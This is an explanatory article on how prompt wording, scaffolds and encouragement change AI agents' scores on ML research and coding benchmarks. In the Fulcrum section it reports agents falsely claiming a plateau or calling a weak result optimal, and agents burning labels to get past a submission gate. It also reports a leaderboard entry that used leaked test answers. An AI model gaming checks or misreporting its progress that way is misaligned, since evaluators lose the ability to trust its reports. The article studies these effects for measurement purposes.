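# How task wording and system prompts change AI agents' scores on machine learning research tasks

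## What an ML research agent is told and how it is scored

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it run code, read files and act on the results, often for hours and unattended. That program is called the scaffold, or the harness in some sources. It supplies the model's prompts and tools, stores its memory and contains the rules for when to stop. Researchers now give these agents machine learning (ML) tasks, such as training a model that predicts well on unseen data, making a training script run faster, or reproducing the experiments in a published paper.

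*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) and *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), both by researchers working at or with OpenAI, propose using their benchmarks to measure model autonomy for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An agent that can do ML research unaided could speed up AI development, and the labs want to know how close their models are to being able to do this.

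Every AI agent scored on a machine learning research task works from written instructions that could have been worded differently. It is hard to establish how much the wording changes the score, because "the prompt" is several texts, often written by different people, and an agent's score also varies between attempts with identical wording.

### Three benchmarks and their scores in 2026

MLE-bench consists of 75 finished competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Chan and colleagues classed 22 as low complexity, 38 as medium and 15 as high, based on how long an experienced engineer would need. The 22 low-complexity competitions form the Lite subset, meant for evaluators who lack the resources to run the whole set. Grading code compares the agent's predictions with the original participants' results and awards medals by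 Kaggle's rules. Bronze requires a top 10% finish in a competition with 1,000 or more teams, but only a top 40% finish in one with fewer than 250. The main score is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn any medal.

In 2024 the best set-up reached 16.9%. In April 2026 the top entry on the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository was a system combining four models, which scored 77.78%. That entry is marked for known leakage, meaning its developers acknowledged using test answers that some task files accidentally reveal. The best unmarked entries scored 61.33% overall and 80.30% on Lite. Some of the tasks are defective. In one Lite competition, Random Acts of Pizza, a single data field reveals the outcome, and OpenAI has postponed repairs until a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating existing entries.

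PaperBench sets a longer task, in which the agent receives one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and has to reproduce its results from scratch, without looking at the original code. Starace and colleagues wrote each paper's grading rubric with one of its authors, and the rubrics contain 8,316 individually gradable requirements in total. The replication score is the weighted share of requirements that the agent's work meets. The best agent in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports scores of 30.52% and 33.73% for two newer models with a new scaffold, compared with 20.60% and 22.58% with the better of PaperBench's own two scaffolds. A different model graded these runs, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from the original study. The nearest evidence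 for the latest models comes from another benchmark, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers 93 reproduction tasks from many disciplines. GPT-6 Astra earned 59.08% in partial credit there but scored above 90% on only 13 tasks.

RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the smallest of the three. The survey *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) describes seven environments, each with one ML task in which the agent tries to reduce either a running time or a loss (a number that measures a model's error). Most of the tasks give the agent a scoring function so it can check its progress. On its *RE-Bench* page, Stanford AIMS Lab converts METR's run logs into pass or fail and reports scores of 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A better prompt could barely raise a score of 0.97, even if it improved the agent's work.

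### One attempt from start to finish

PaperBench is the easiest benchmark to follow step by step, because Starace and colleagues printed nearly all the text that their agents received.

An agent first receives the system prompt, the standing instructions that stay the same across tasks. PaperBench adapted the prompt for its main scaffold, BasicAgent, from the default text of an open-source evaluation toolkit, then edited it after trial runs on a few papers. In those trials, some models described a plan for replicating the paper but wrote no code. Reasoning models such as o1 tried to finish everything in a single reply, and others never read the whole paper or ended the attempt very quickly. In response, the final prompt includes the demand "ACTUALLY REPLICATE the paper YOURSELF", an instruction to work bit by bit, and a reminder that the file reader shows only one page at a time. Trials with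 other models would probably have led to a different prompt.

The task statement comes next. It covers the goal, the files, how the work will earn credit and the form of the submission. In PaperBench it is one long message. In MLE-bench it has two parts, a general file that is the same for all 75 competitions and a description copied from the competition's Kaggle pages. A clause gives the general file priority where the two conflict. Chan and colleagues passed the general file directly to two of their scaffolds and told the third to read it.

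Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. BasicAgent offers a command line, a Python tool, a web browser, a file reader and a tool for ending the attempt. Starace and colleagues presented this last tool, originally called "submit", as "end task" to discourage the model from using it too soon. Chan and colleagues had the same problem with a scaffold called MLAB, so they rewrote the description of its "Final Answer" tool to make clear that the agent should first exhaust every way of improving its solution.

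Agents also receive text while they work. In MLE-bench, each turn ends with a note of the time and steps remaining, and one scaffold, AIDE, keeps prompting the model for a better solution until time or steps run out. PaperBench's second scaffold, IterativeAgent, asks the model for only the next step at every turn, which helped some models and hurt another. Agents don't always follow these instructions. MLAB and OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, sometimes stopped within minutes although they were told to keep improving for the full 24 hours, and agents often didn't use MLE-bench's format checker although their prompts encouraged it.

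In PaperBench, the agent submits a code repository with a script named reproduce.sh. The evaluators copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script. A language model then judges the submission, scoring each individual requirement in the rubric 1 or 0. Some requirements concern the code, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. Requirements are grouped under broader ones, which get the weighted average of their parts' scores. If a broader requirement has two parts with weights 3 and 1 and only the heavier part passes, it scores 75%. The judge's decisions agree fairly well with those of human graders (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). MLE-bench scores a table of predictions without a judge. The agent must save the table at a fixed location, and an attempt without that file fails even if the agent trained a good model.

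Changing any of these layers to improve a model's results is part of what evaluators call elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give, without claiming that the model itself has changed. The scaffold as a whole can affect scores greatly. Chan and colleagues measured a medal rate for GPT-4o of 8.7% in AIDE, 4.4% in OpenHands and 0.8% in MLAB. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also found dramatic differences between scaffolds using the same model on ML engineering tasks. But scaffolds differ in their code as well as their wording. AIDE, for example, was built specifically for Kaggle and searches through a tree of candidate solutions, so we can't tell from these differences how much the text alone contributed.

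### Sentences that could have been different

Instruction variants are different versions of the instructions for the same task, all graded the same way. A paraphrase is a variant that changes the wording but keeps the information. The table pairs sentences from MLE-bench's general instruction file and BasicAgent's system prompt with changes an evaluator could reasonably have made. These changes are invented for illustration.

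| Kind of change | Existing text | Possible variant |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewording | "Your goal is to achieve the best score possible on the competition task." (MLE-bench) | "Aim for the highest score you can reach in this competition." |
| Information supplied | "You are participating in *MLE-bench*, an offline version of Kaggle competitions" (MLE-bench) | The same task, with neither the benchmark nor Kaggle named |
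| Encouragement | "Keep working until the time limit expires." (PaperBench) | No such sentence, or a claim that experts have reached a certain score |
| Guidance on ideas | None on which kind of model to build (MLE-bench) | "Start with a small pretrained model and combine several models at the end." |
| Rules on methods | "You may not hand-label the data to produce a submission file." (MLE-bench) | A longer list of forbidden shortcuts, or no rule at all |

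A change in score means something different in each row. If a paraphrase changes the score, the benchmark is measuring something nobody meant it to measure. If an added fact changes the score, the fact may have made the task easier. A rule against a shortcut can lower the score while making it a more accurate measure of the agent's ability.

A sentence in a task prompt can fit more than one category. PaperBench's task statement describes the work as difficult and adds that a good solution should need the full time limit, which both encourages and informs the agent. It also includes a warning that the agent may not manage everything in the time allowed and a promise of partial credit. Starace and colleagues found that most models still ended early, usually with the explanation that their instructions called for only a partial reproduction. The warning and the promise of partial credit may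 have led to that explanation, though nobody tested the task statement without them.

Some of the file's factual statements were also imprecise. It allows the reproduction script up to seven days, but the evaluators capped it at 12 hours. The shorter limit did no harm, since the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. The file also mentions a rubric that the agent might or might not receive, but in the benchmark's standard set-up the agent never sees one. PaperBench also allows a scaffold to ignore the task statement's wording and prompt the model in its own way, so two published PaperBench scores can be based on quite different texts.

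### Identical instructions, different scores

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Starace and colleagues ran o1 in BasicAgent three times on each paper, with the same instructions every time. On a paper about adapting image models, o1's replication scores were 44.8%, 22.9% and 9.8%.

If an evaluator had used one version of the prompt for the first of those runs and a paraphrase for the third, the rewording would have appeared to lower the score by 35 points, even though it had no effect. A language model normally picks each next piece of text partly by chance from a range of likely continuations, so two runs can diverge in the first few minutes. One might begin with the paper's main experiment and the other with a minor one, and that difference can grow over twelve hours. In PaperBench, the judge adds more variation because it can grade the same submission differently on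 a second reading.

Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation between runs, but a lot remains. o1's published scores average 15.0% for the first run on all 20 papers, 11.5% for the second and 13.3% for the third, a spread of 3.5 points with the same instructions. If a new prompt raised o1 from 11.5% to 15.0% in a single pass, that would therefore not show that the prompt helped.

Medal scoring is more abrupt than rubric scoring, because a slightly better or worse prediction can move a run across the bronze line. On Lite, one medal changes the result of a single pass by 4.5 points. In MLE-bench's tests, an agent that won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt won them in 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted, so its results varied even under identical instructions. OpenAI calls agents "quite high-variance" and therefore advises at least three runs per competition.

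Showing that wording affects scores therefore requires enough runs of each variant to distinguish the difference between variants from the variation among runs of the same variant. These runs are expensive. One pass through MLE-bench at the standard 24 hours per competition takes 1,800 hours of GPU time. Starace and colleagues estimate that one pass through PaperBench with o1 in IterativeAgent costs about $8,000 before grading. At that price, comparing two wordings with three runs per paper for each would cost about $48,000.

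## Rewording a task, and changing what it says

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers must give the agent the same information in every version of a task, which is harder than it sounds.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had GPT-4o paraphrase the tasks in two agent benchmarks and told it to preserve all the original information. One example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase includes the words "whats the population of paris according to recent census data", which makes the task easier because the agent no longer has to work out the country or the capital. In another example, an airline customer has three bags to check in, but one paraphrase mentions three bags without saying that they need checking in, a detail the booking depends on.

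Other rewrites deliberately change the information in a task. Chan and colleagues rewrote MLE-bench's competition descriptions to hide their origin. They were testing for contamination, where a model does well on a task because its training data included the task or its solutions. A model that recognises a Kaggle competition's name may remember what the winners did, so its score on the disguised version could reflect the loss of that information as well as the new wording.

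### Single questions and rigid graders

The early evidence on wording comes from single-turn tests, in which a language model answers one question at a time without tools. Several groups, including Sclar and colleagues (2023) and Mizrahi and colleagues in *State of What Art?* (2024), reported that changing the prompt template could change how models ranked on a benchmark. Because models might have seen some of the paraphrased instructions during training and do better on those, Mizrahi and colleagues also tested 7 to 12 instructions per task that people had written after the models were trained. They saw similar inconsistencies.

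Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that grading methods contributed to the changes in scores when prompts were reworded. For multiple-choice questions, many evaluators count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what the model writes. For open questions, they often extract an answer by fixed rules and compare it with a reference. Under either method, a correct answer can be marked wrong because a new template led the model to express it in a form the method doesn't handle.

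To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates differed in their instructions, in how they labelled the options and in how they asked for a response. Where a benchmark had a rule-based grader, the researchers compared it with a second grader, which was a language model. This grader was given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and judged whether the response meant the same thing as the correct answer.

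On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under the conventional grader, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of models also varied less across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means that every template puts the models in the same order. For the same four open-source models, the correlation on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 with the conventional grader to 0.92 with the language model as judge.

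The correlation rose less on other benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it went from 0.15 to 0.50 for those four models, so wording still affected their order a good deal. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 for GPQA Diamond also includes three commercial models. Adding clearly stronger models makes the ranking more stable, because a small change in score won't drop them below the weaker ones.

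On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, rankings were about as stable under the rule-based grader as under the language model judge (0.96 for both). The rule-based grader simplifies expressions and checks whether two of them are mathematically equivalent. A rule-based grader can therefore work well if it recognises a correct answer in different forms.

Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right under every template or wrong under every template on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. The models always chose their most likely next piece of text, so random sampling doesn't explain why the other answers switched between right and wrong. Average accuracy stayed steady because each template gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Gains and losses cancel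 out less dependably across the 20 papers of PaperBench or the seven environments of RE-Bench than across hundreds of questions.

Two other single-turn studies examined paraphrasing. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of paraphrases rose to five. This is limited evidence that scores change, because adding paraphrases can't reduce the number of distinct answers, and two different wrong answers earn the same mark. *Say It Another Way* (2025) measured scores directly, and its results show that an average close to zero can hide effects in opposite directions. On BBQ, a test of social bias, paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B by only 0.12% overall, but a more formal style raised it by 1.92% and replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 1.6%.

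### Agents that act on the instructions

Hua and colleagues' explanation applies only partly to agents whose graders run code. A test that runs a program checks what the program does, so an unusual explanation from the agent doesn't lower its score. MLE-bench's grader doesn't depend on the agent's prose either, and both are like the MATH grader in this way.

Some grading still depends on exact matches, though, such as the file locations and names that MLE-bench and PaperBench require. A software test that calls a function by name will fail a correct solution that names the function differently, so SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, supplies function names and signatures with some of its tasks. If a rewrite made one of these details vague, the score could drop sharply even though the agent's work was just as good. The rewrite would no longer be a paraphrase, but someone rewording a long task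 statement in a hurry could easily make this mistake.

Wording can also change what an agent does. A slightly different reading of the request may change the agent's first search or the first file it opens, and every later step builds on that first step. A better grader wouldn't remove this effect, because the agent would have done different work.

Rabanser and colleagues looked for it in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, neither of which involves ML research. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent does customer service, talking to a simulated customer and changing database records. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

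Each task had five paraphrases that imitated hurried typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, the simulated customer also wrote its later messages in this style. The measure was the ratio of each model's accuracy on the paraphrases to its accuracy on the original text, capped at 1.

When instructions were reworded, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several had pronounced drops on GAIA. The newest models generally did somewhat better than older ones, though models still differed widely. Most models were less affected by failing tools and reformatted data than by reworded instructions, which Rabanser and colleagues found counterintuitive. Rewording didn't consistently affect harder GAIA questions more than easy ones.

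Rabanser and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to how much freedom each one gives an agent. In τ-bench only a few sequences of actions make sense, so an agent usually takes the same actions when a request is reworded. In GAIA, a different reading of the question can lead to a completely different web search, and the error grows in later steps.

This is plausible, but the graders differ as well. GAIA accepts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, apart from small differences in formatting, whereas τ-bench checks the final state of the database. Hua and colleagues' explanation would therefore also predict larger losses on GAIA, since a casually worded question might draw a casually worded answer, which the GAIA grader would mark wrong. Regrading the GAIA answers with a language model judge would help separate the two explanations. The paraphrases are a third possible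 cause, since some may have changed the information, as the printed examples did.

Gupta (2025) tested agents in *ReliabilityBench* on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with a more forgiving grader that checks only whether the agent reached the right end state. The success rate of agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% at the medium level of alteration. Gupta attributes the fall to brittleness to paraphrasing, but the medium level also adds irrelevant details and corrections partway through the task. Following an instruction that the user later corrects is a different kind of error from misunderstanding a synonym, so the 8.8-point fall is better evidence about messy requests than about paraphrases.

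A study of computer security agents gives a more reassuring result. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the stages of a simulated break-in in *PentestEval*. As a check, they paraphrased each prompt template once and reran three models. Their main conclusions stayed the same, but one paraphrase is a light test, and individual scores can change without altering the conclusions.

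In the same paper, wording did matter in one stage, where models had to decide whether a known weakness applied to the software version on the target machine. They often failed when the affected versions appeared as a symbolic range, with inequality signs around the product's name. They succeeded when a sentence stated that the weakness affected versions 5.0.0 through 5.0.23. About half of the errors that Yang and colleagues observed in this stage came from misread version numbers. Weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, made these errors most often, and both of those models are now old. Still, the example shows that two texts with the same information can differ in how hard they are to read correctly, especially where they contain technical notation.

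### Separating style from information in coding requests

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), a software engineering study, most carefully separates wording from information. It started from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a code repository and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. The grader runs tests on the changed code, and the resolution rate is the share of tasks for which the code passes.

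These descriptions come mostly from GitHub issue reports, and people don't usually write to coding agents that way. Kim and colleagues examined 718 opening requests from real users and found that 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with miscellaneous details such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. In addition, 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

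To study the two differences separately, the researchers built families of requests, with every request in a family describing the same underlying task. GPT-5.4 first sorted the sentences of each description into categories without rewriting them. The categories for a bug were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment and additional information. The categories for a feature were the request, its motivation and additional information. The model then rewrote the text as a casual, confident command, in the style of a typical user, but left code, error messages and file paths unchanged. After people and a second model checked the results, 381 families remained, 192 for bugs and 189 for features.

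Kim and colleagues first measured the combined effect of casual wording and missing information. They gave seven models realistic requests, which had both, and ran each model three times per condition in the same simple scaffold. Resolution rates fell by 6.4 points on average compared with the original descriptions. Every model did worse, with losses ranging from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The loss was 9.1 points for bugs and 3.7 for features. Six of the seven models also took slightly more steps, which suggests that they looked for the missing information and often didn't find it.

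The models' ranking also differed between the two sets of descriptions. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. It gained 3.7 points relative to Qwen3.7 Plus (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3).

For four of the models, Kim and colleagues then measured the parts of the combined effect separately. They rewrote the full description in casual style, then removed one category of information at a time. In the table, the rewording rows compare the casual version with the original, and the other rows compare the text after each removal with the text before it.

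| Change to the request | Task type | Average change (points) | Range across four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual rewording, all information kept | Bug | 0.0 | -1.6 to +0.9 |
| Casual rewording, all information kept | Feature | -1.8 | -3.9 to +0.7 |
| Additional information, environment and reproduction steps removed | Bug | -1.8 | about -3.6 to -0.3 |
| Desired behaviour removed | Bug | -8.0 | -8.9 to -7.1 |
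| Additional information removed | Feature | +0.7 | +0.2 to +1.9 |
| Motivation removed | Feature | -3.4 | -7.1 to -1.8 |

Style alone made little difference. None of the eight comparisons (four models on two types of task) was statistically significant, and some models improved slightly. The changes were also similar in size to the variation between runs. With the original descriptions, the standard deviation across three runs was 0.3 to 2.5 points for these models.

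That doesn't rule out smaller effects. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of style runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The intervals for bugs are narrower, and none includes a loss of 6 points. Kim and colleagues also changed four aspects of style together, so one could have helped while another hurt, as happened with formality and synonyms in *Say It Another Way*. The rewriting left the technical text unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test changes of notation like the version ranges that confused models in PentestEval.

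Some of the information in a request mattered much more. Removing the desired behaviour from a bug request lowered the resolution rate by 7.1 to 8.9 points, a significant drop for all four models. To check that this didn't depend on the order of removal, Kim and colleagues added the same information to five different versions of the request and tested two DeepSeek models on each. The resolution rate rose in all ten comparisons, by 6.4 to 10.4 points, and seven of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests.

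One of the benchmark's examples, a request to fix an error about duplicate glossary terms that differ only in capitalisation, suggests why. An agent could stop the error message by treating the two spellings as separate terms, merging them, or suppressing the warning, but the tests might accept only one of these fixes. With a sentence describing the desired behaviour, the agent knows which one to make.

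Some of the 8 points may come from telling the agent what the tests check, which is more than an ordinary user would know to say. Each SWE-bench Pro task comes with a list of requirements that specifies the behaviour the tests will check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the description before GPT-5.4 sorted it, so for tasks from that benchmark, the desired-behaviour category probably includes text written to match the tests.

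Stating the motivation for a feature request helped less consistently. It raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 7.1 points, but the other three models gained only 1.8 to 2.8 points, and those gains weren't significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that a feature request already describes the desired behaviour, so there is less to add.

Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the environment brought no measurable benefit, and in one case removing the environment details significantly improved a model's result. A likely reason is that the agent has the software and can check the version or trigger the error itself. It often can't find the intended behaviour in the repository, though, because the person making the request may be the only one who knows it. Length was a poor guide to usefulness. For bugs, adding the desired behaviour to a bare problem statement gave resolution rates 3.8 to 6.1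 points higher than adding miscellaneous information.

The study didn't include the strongest coding models of its time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and a more capable model might guess the missing intention more often. There was little sign of such an advantage among the seven models tested. Each lost between 10% and 16% of its original score, and the strongest lost as many points as any other. The agents also couldn't ask what the user wanted, which in ordinary use could recover some of the missing information. The ML research benchmarks described earlier don't normally allow questions either.

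### What carries over to machine learning research

None of these studies measured the effect of paraphrasing on an ML research task. The coding results are the closest comparison, because the agents worked in a real software environment and the graders ran their code. Based on those results, a faithful paraphrase of an MLE-bench or PaperBench task would probably change the average score by a couple of points at most.

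That estimate is uncertain. An ML research task leaves more choices open than a bug fix does. If Rabanser and colleagues are right that wording matters more when an agent has more freedom of action, a phrase that happens to suggest one type of model could lead an agent to spend hours on a different approach. On the other hand, the evaluator doesn't write much of what an ML research agent reads. In PaperBench, the agent reads an entire paper, which stays the same when the task statement is paraphrased.

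A style effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found would also be hard to detect. Their average style effect for feature requests was only about half the spread between identical runs of o1 on PaperBench. An 8-point loss, like the one from removing the desired behaviour, would be much easier to detect.

The information in a task statement therefore deserves more attention than its style. If the coding results carry over, the facts that matter most will be those the agent can't discover on its own. An agent can count the rows in a dataset or check how much memory its GPU has, but it can't reliably infer which metric the grader will use or whether a partial reproduction of a paper will earn credit. An evaluator who shortens a prompt by cutting a fact the agent can't infer makes the task harder.

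## Encouragement and statements about what score is attainable

An agent can't easily find out how good a score is possible. If its model is stuck at 70% accuracy, the limit might be 72%, or a different method might reach 95%. An agent that can't tell which is true may stop too soon, even if instructed to keep going.

In June 2026, Fulcrum Research, which studies agents that work on long tasks, published a blog post called *Agents are under-elicited*. In it, Uzay Girit and three colleagues tested both general encouragement and a statement about what score was attainable.

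### Learning what a hidden judge likes

The agent's task in this study is to find out what kind of poetry a judge prefers. The agent writes guidelines for poems, a second model writes poems that follow them, and a third model, the judge, scores each poem against a rubric that the agent never sees. Fulcrum's *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, the earlier post that introduced the task, describes rubrics based on the styles of various poets, including Milton. Each rubric gives partial credit, so the agent's score rises even if it discovers only some of the judge's preferences.

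The agent has a fixed budget of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labels, and scoring a poem uses one label. The agent decides how many labels to use on each version of its guidelines. Smaller batches save labels but give less reliable average scores. When the agent submits its final guidelines, Fulcrum tests them on new poem topics and rescales the results so that 0 is the score with no guidance and 1 is the score when the poem writer can see the rubric. A score above 1 is possible because seeing the rubric doesn't guarantee the best poems.

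Fulcrum splits an agent's performance into efficiency, which is how much the score improves for each label used, and propensity, which is how much of the label budget the agent uses before it stops. A low score can mean that the agent learned little from each label, or that it quit while it was still improving.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent in most of the experiments. With a budget of 10,000 labels and no special prompting, it stopped after using 2,600 on average and scored 0.47. With larger budgets, agents used more labels but a smaller share of the budget. A stronger model didn't solve this problem. Claude Fable 5 did better than all the other models on small budgets, but it didn't improve at the largest budget, where it matched Opus 4.6.

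Some agents run out of budget rather than stopping too soon. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn a language model's abilities into a cheap, reusable product. In 21 of 60 runs, the agent used up its budget of 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) before it chose to submit. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, often declared its work complete early. Telling an agent to keep going could help a model like Flash-Lite, but an agent that already uses too many tokens needs to watch its budget instead.

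### Three prompts and an appeal to try harder

Fulcrum's first prompt, the learnability statement, described the judge's preferences as "learnable from train feedback". It stated that near-perfect guidelines existed, scoring around 9 on the judge's scale, for example, and that a score around 4 was far from the best. The second prompt gave advice on how to iterate, such as looking for qualitatively different hypotheses, comparing high- and low-scoring examples, and running controlled comparisons. The third prompt combined the two.

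At a budget of 1,000 labels, the learnability statement had its clearest effect on GPT-5.5, whose score rose from 0.133 to 0.412 when Fulcrum added only that statement. The score is the fraction of the gap between no guidance and seeing the rubric that the agent closed. The effect on Opus 4.6 was smaller.

Fulcrum used the combined prompt for its main experiments, partly because it had already run many of them that way. Those results therefore can't show how much the advice on iterating added.

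At a budget of 10,000, the prompted agents scored higher than the unprompted agents even though they used fewer labels. They also used about 1.3 times as many tokens, apparently because they spent more time thinking about each result. In Fulcrum's terms, the prompt raised efficiency and left propensity roughly unchanged.

Fulcrum also tried general encouragement, but it had no positive effect. A long addition to the system prompt told the agent to really try and explained what that means, without mentioning the task. Fulcrum reports this result only in a short list of failed methods, and notes that these might work with more development.

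### Combining the prompt with scaffold changes

Fulcrum also changed the scaffold to make agents use more of their budgets. The table shows four of these changes and their results at 10,000 labels with the combined prompt.

| Scaffold change | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work-harder loop | Saves each submission, then tells the agent to keep improving it | Agents kept replying but stopped spending labels |
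| Submission gate | Tells the agent that the final test unlocks once it has spent 95% of its labels | Agents used nearly all their labels, but wasted many |
| Handoff | Replaces the agent after each submission with a new one, which gets a summary and all the files | Among the highest scores |
| Context compaction | Shortens the agent's record of its work every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

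The work-harder loop repeats encouragement at every submission. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually claimed it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas, although on average these runs had more than half their labels left. One agent called its submission optimal at an average score of 4.125, about the level described in the learnability statement as far from the best. With the submission gate, agents got rid of their remaining labels by scoring large batches of poems from guidelines they had already tested.

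Handoff and compaction both reduce how much earlier text is in the agent's context. This helped even when agents were already using nearly all their labels. At a budget of 1,000 labels, Fulcrum divided the work among five successive agents with 200 each. These runs scored higher than runs with the prompt alone and used about 2.4 times as many tokens.

The prompt and the scaffold changes also strengthened each other. Handoff helped without the prompt, but Fulcrum found that the learnability instructions compounded its effect. One possible reason is that a new agent inherits its predecessor's summary, which may include a claim that nothing better can be found. An agent that knows a near-perfect solution exists has reason to doubt that claim.

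Fulcrum's main result is that elicitation roughly doubled scores at every budget. Elicitation included both the prompt and the handoff, so the gain cannot be attributed to the prompt alone. At 10,000 labels, the two together raised the score from 0.47 to 0.85 and the average number of labels used from 2,600 to 9,800.

These results come from an artificial task with only five judges, all of which score poetry. The work-harder loop has 15 runs, about three per judge. Fulcrum designed the task and the prompts, ran the experiments and published the results on its own blog. It chose the task partly because scores improve smoothly, whereas an agent doing ML research can work for hours before a new idea improves anything. The study is good evidence that a statement about the attainable score can have a large effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on MLE-bench or PaperBench.

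### Emotional appeals, tips and threats

Emotional appeals encourage a model to do well but contain almost no information about the task. Most research on them used single-turn questions, so it shows whether an appeal improves one answer, but not whether it keeps an agent working.

In the best-known early study, *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote 11 sentences to add to the end of a prompt. One was "This is very important to my career", and others told the model to believe in its abilities. The paper reports relative gains of 8% on Instruction Induction, a set of fairly simple tasks, and 115% on harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection. The table shows the average scores across six models.

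| Tasks | Original prompt | Average of the 11 sentences | Best of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no worked examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, no worked examples | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

Without worked examples, a typical sentence raised the Instruction Induction score by only a third of a point, and GPT-4's score fell from 80.75 to 78.96. The reported gains of 8% and 115% match the averages for the best of the 11 sentences. Some of the apparent gain is luck, because the best score was chosen after trying many prompts. The 115% figure also includes a second set of BIG-Bench prompts, written by an automatic method. The models' average score on those prompts more than tripled, from 2.39 to 7.47, which accounts for most of the 115% gain.

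More recent models respond little to emotional language. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing the user's happiness, anger, fear or another emotion before each question. Accuracy usually changed very little across six benchmarks and three models, though the effects varied more on questions about social situations. Stronger wording, such as "extremely" angry, changed the results only modestly, and sentences written by people produced generally the same pattern as those written by GPT-4o. When they trained a small model to choose an emotion for each question, the gains were more reliable than with any fixed emotion. A fixed sentence may therefore help on some questions and hurt on others.

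In *Prompting Science Report 1*, a Wharton School study, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness sometimes improved a model's performance on a question and sometimes lowered it, and that there was no good way to predict which would happen. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication, describes a similar result from a test of six models on graduate-level questions, in which telling a model to act as an expert did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

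Promising models a tip became popular after a social media post suggested that it improves their responses. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, by adding either a promise of a tip between $1 and $1,000 or a statement that there would be no tip. Like an emotional appeal, the promise of a tip contains no facts that would help with the task.

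*Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) provides some evidence about how threats affect an agent. WUJI, an independent researcher, had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate nine real problems in the code of an AI system, a task closer to ML engineering than most of the tests above. The study compared three conditions with five runs each. In the first, the agent received only the task. In the second, the system prompt told it to exhaust all options and threatened to replace it if it failed. In the third, the system prompt expressed trust in the agent and gave it a five-step debugging method.

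With no added instructions, the agent found an average of 38.6 problems per run that the task description didn't mention. It found 42.4 when threatened and 48.2 with the trust prompt. The gain from threats wasn't statistically significant, but five runs are too few to rule out a real gain of that size. The trust prompt's gain was significant, but it can't be attributed to trust because the prompt also taught a method. WUJI also attributes much of the gain to the structured method.

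WUJI wrote the trust prompt, chose the problems and decided which findings counted as hidden, all of which could favour the trust prompt. An earlier experiment in the same paper reported a larger gain, but its figures are inconsistent because they list 51 hidden problems for the trust prompt and only 33 problems in total, although the total is supposed to include the hidden ones.

### Information or motivation

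Fulcrum's learnability statement included three factual claims: that the feedback was sufficient to learn from, that near-perfect guidelines existed, and that 4 was a poor score. Telling the agent that it could do much better may also have encouraged it. But the appeal to really try, which included none of these claims, didn't help, which suggests that the information mattered more than the encouragement.

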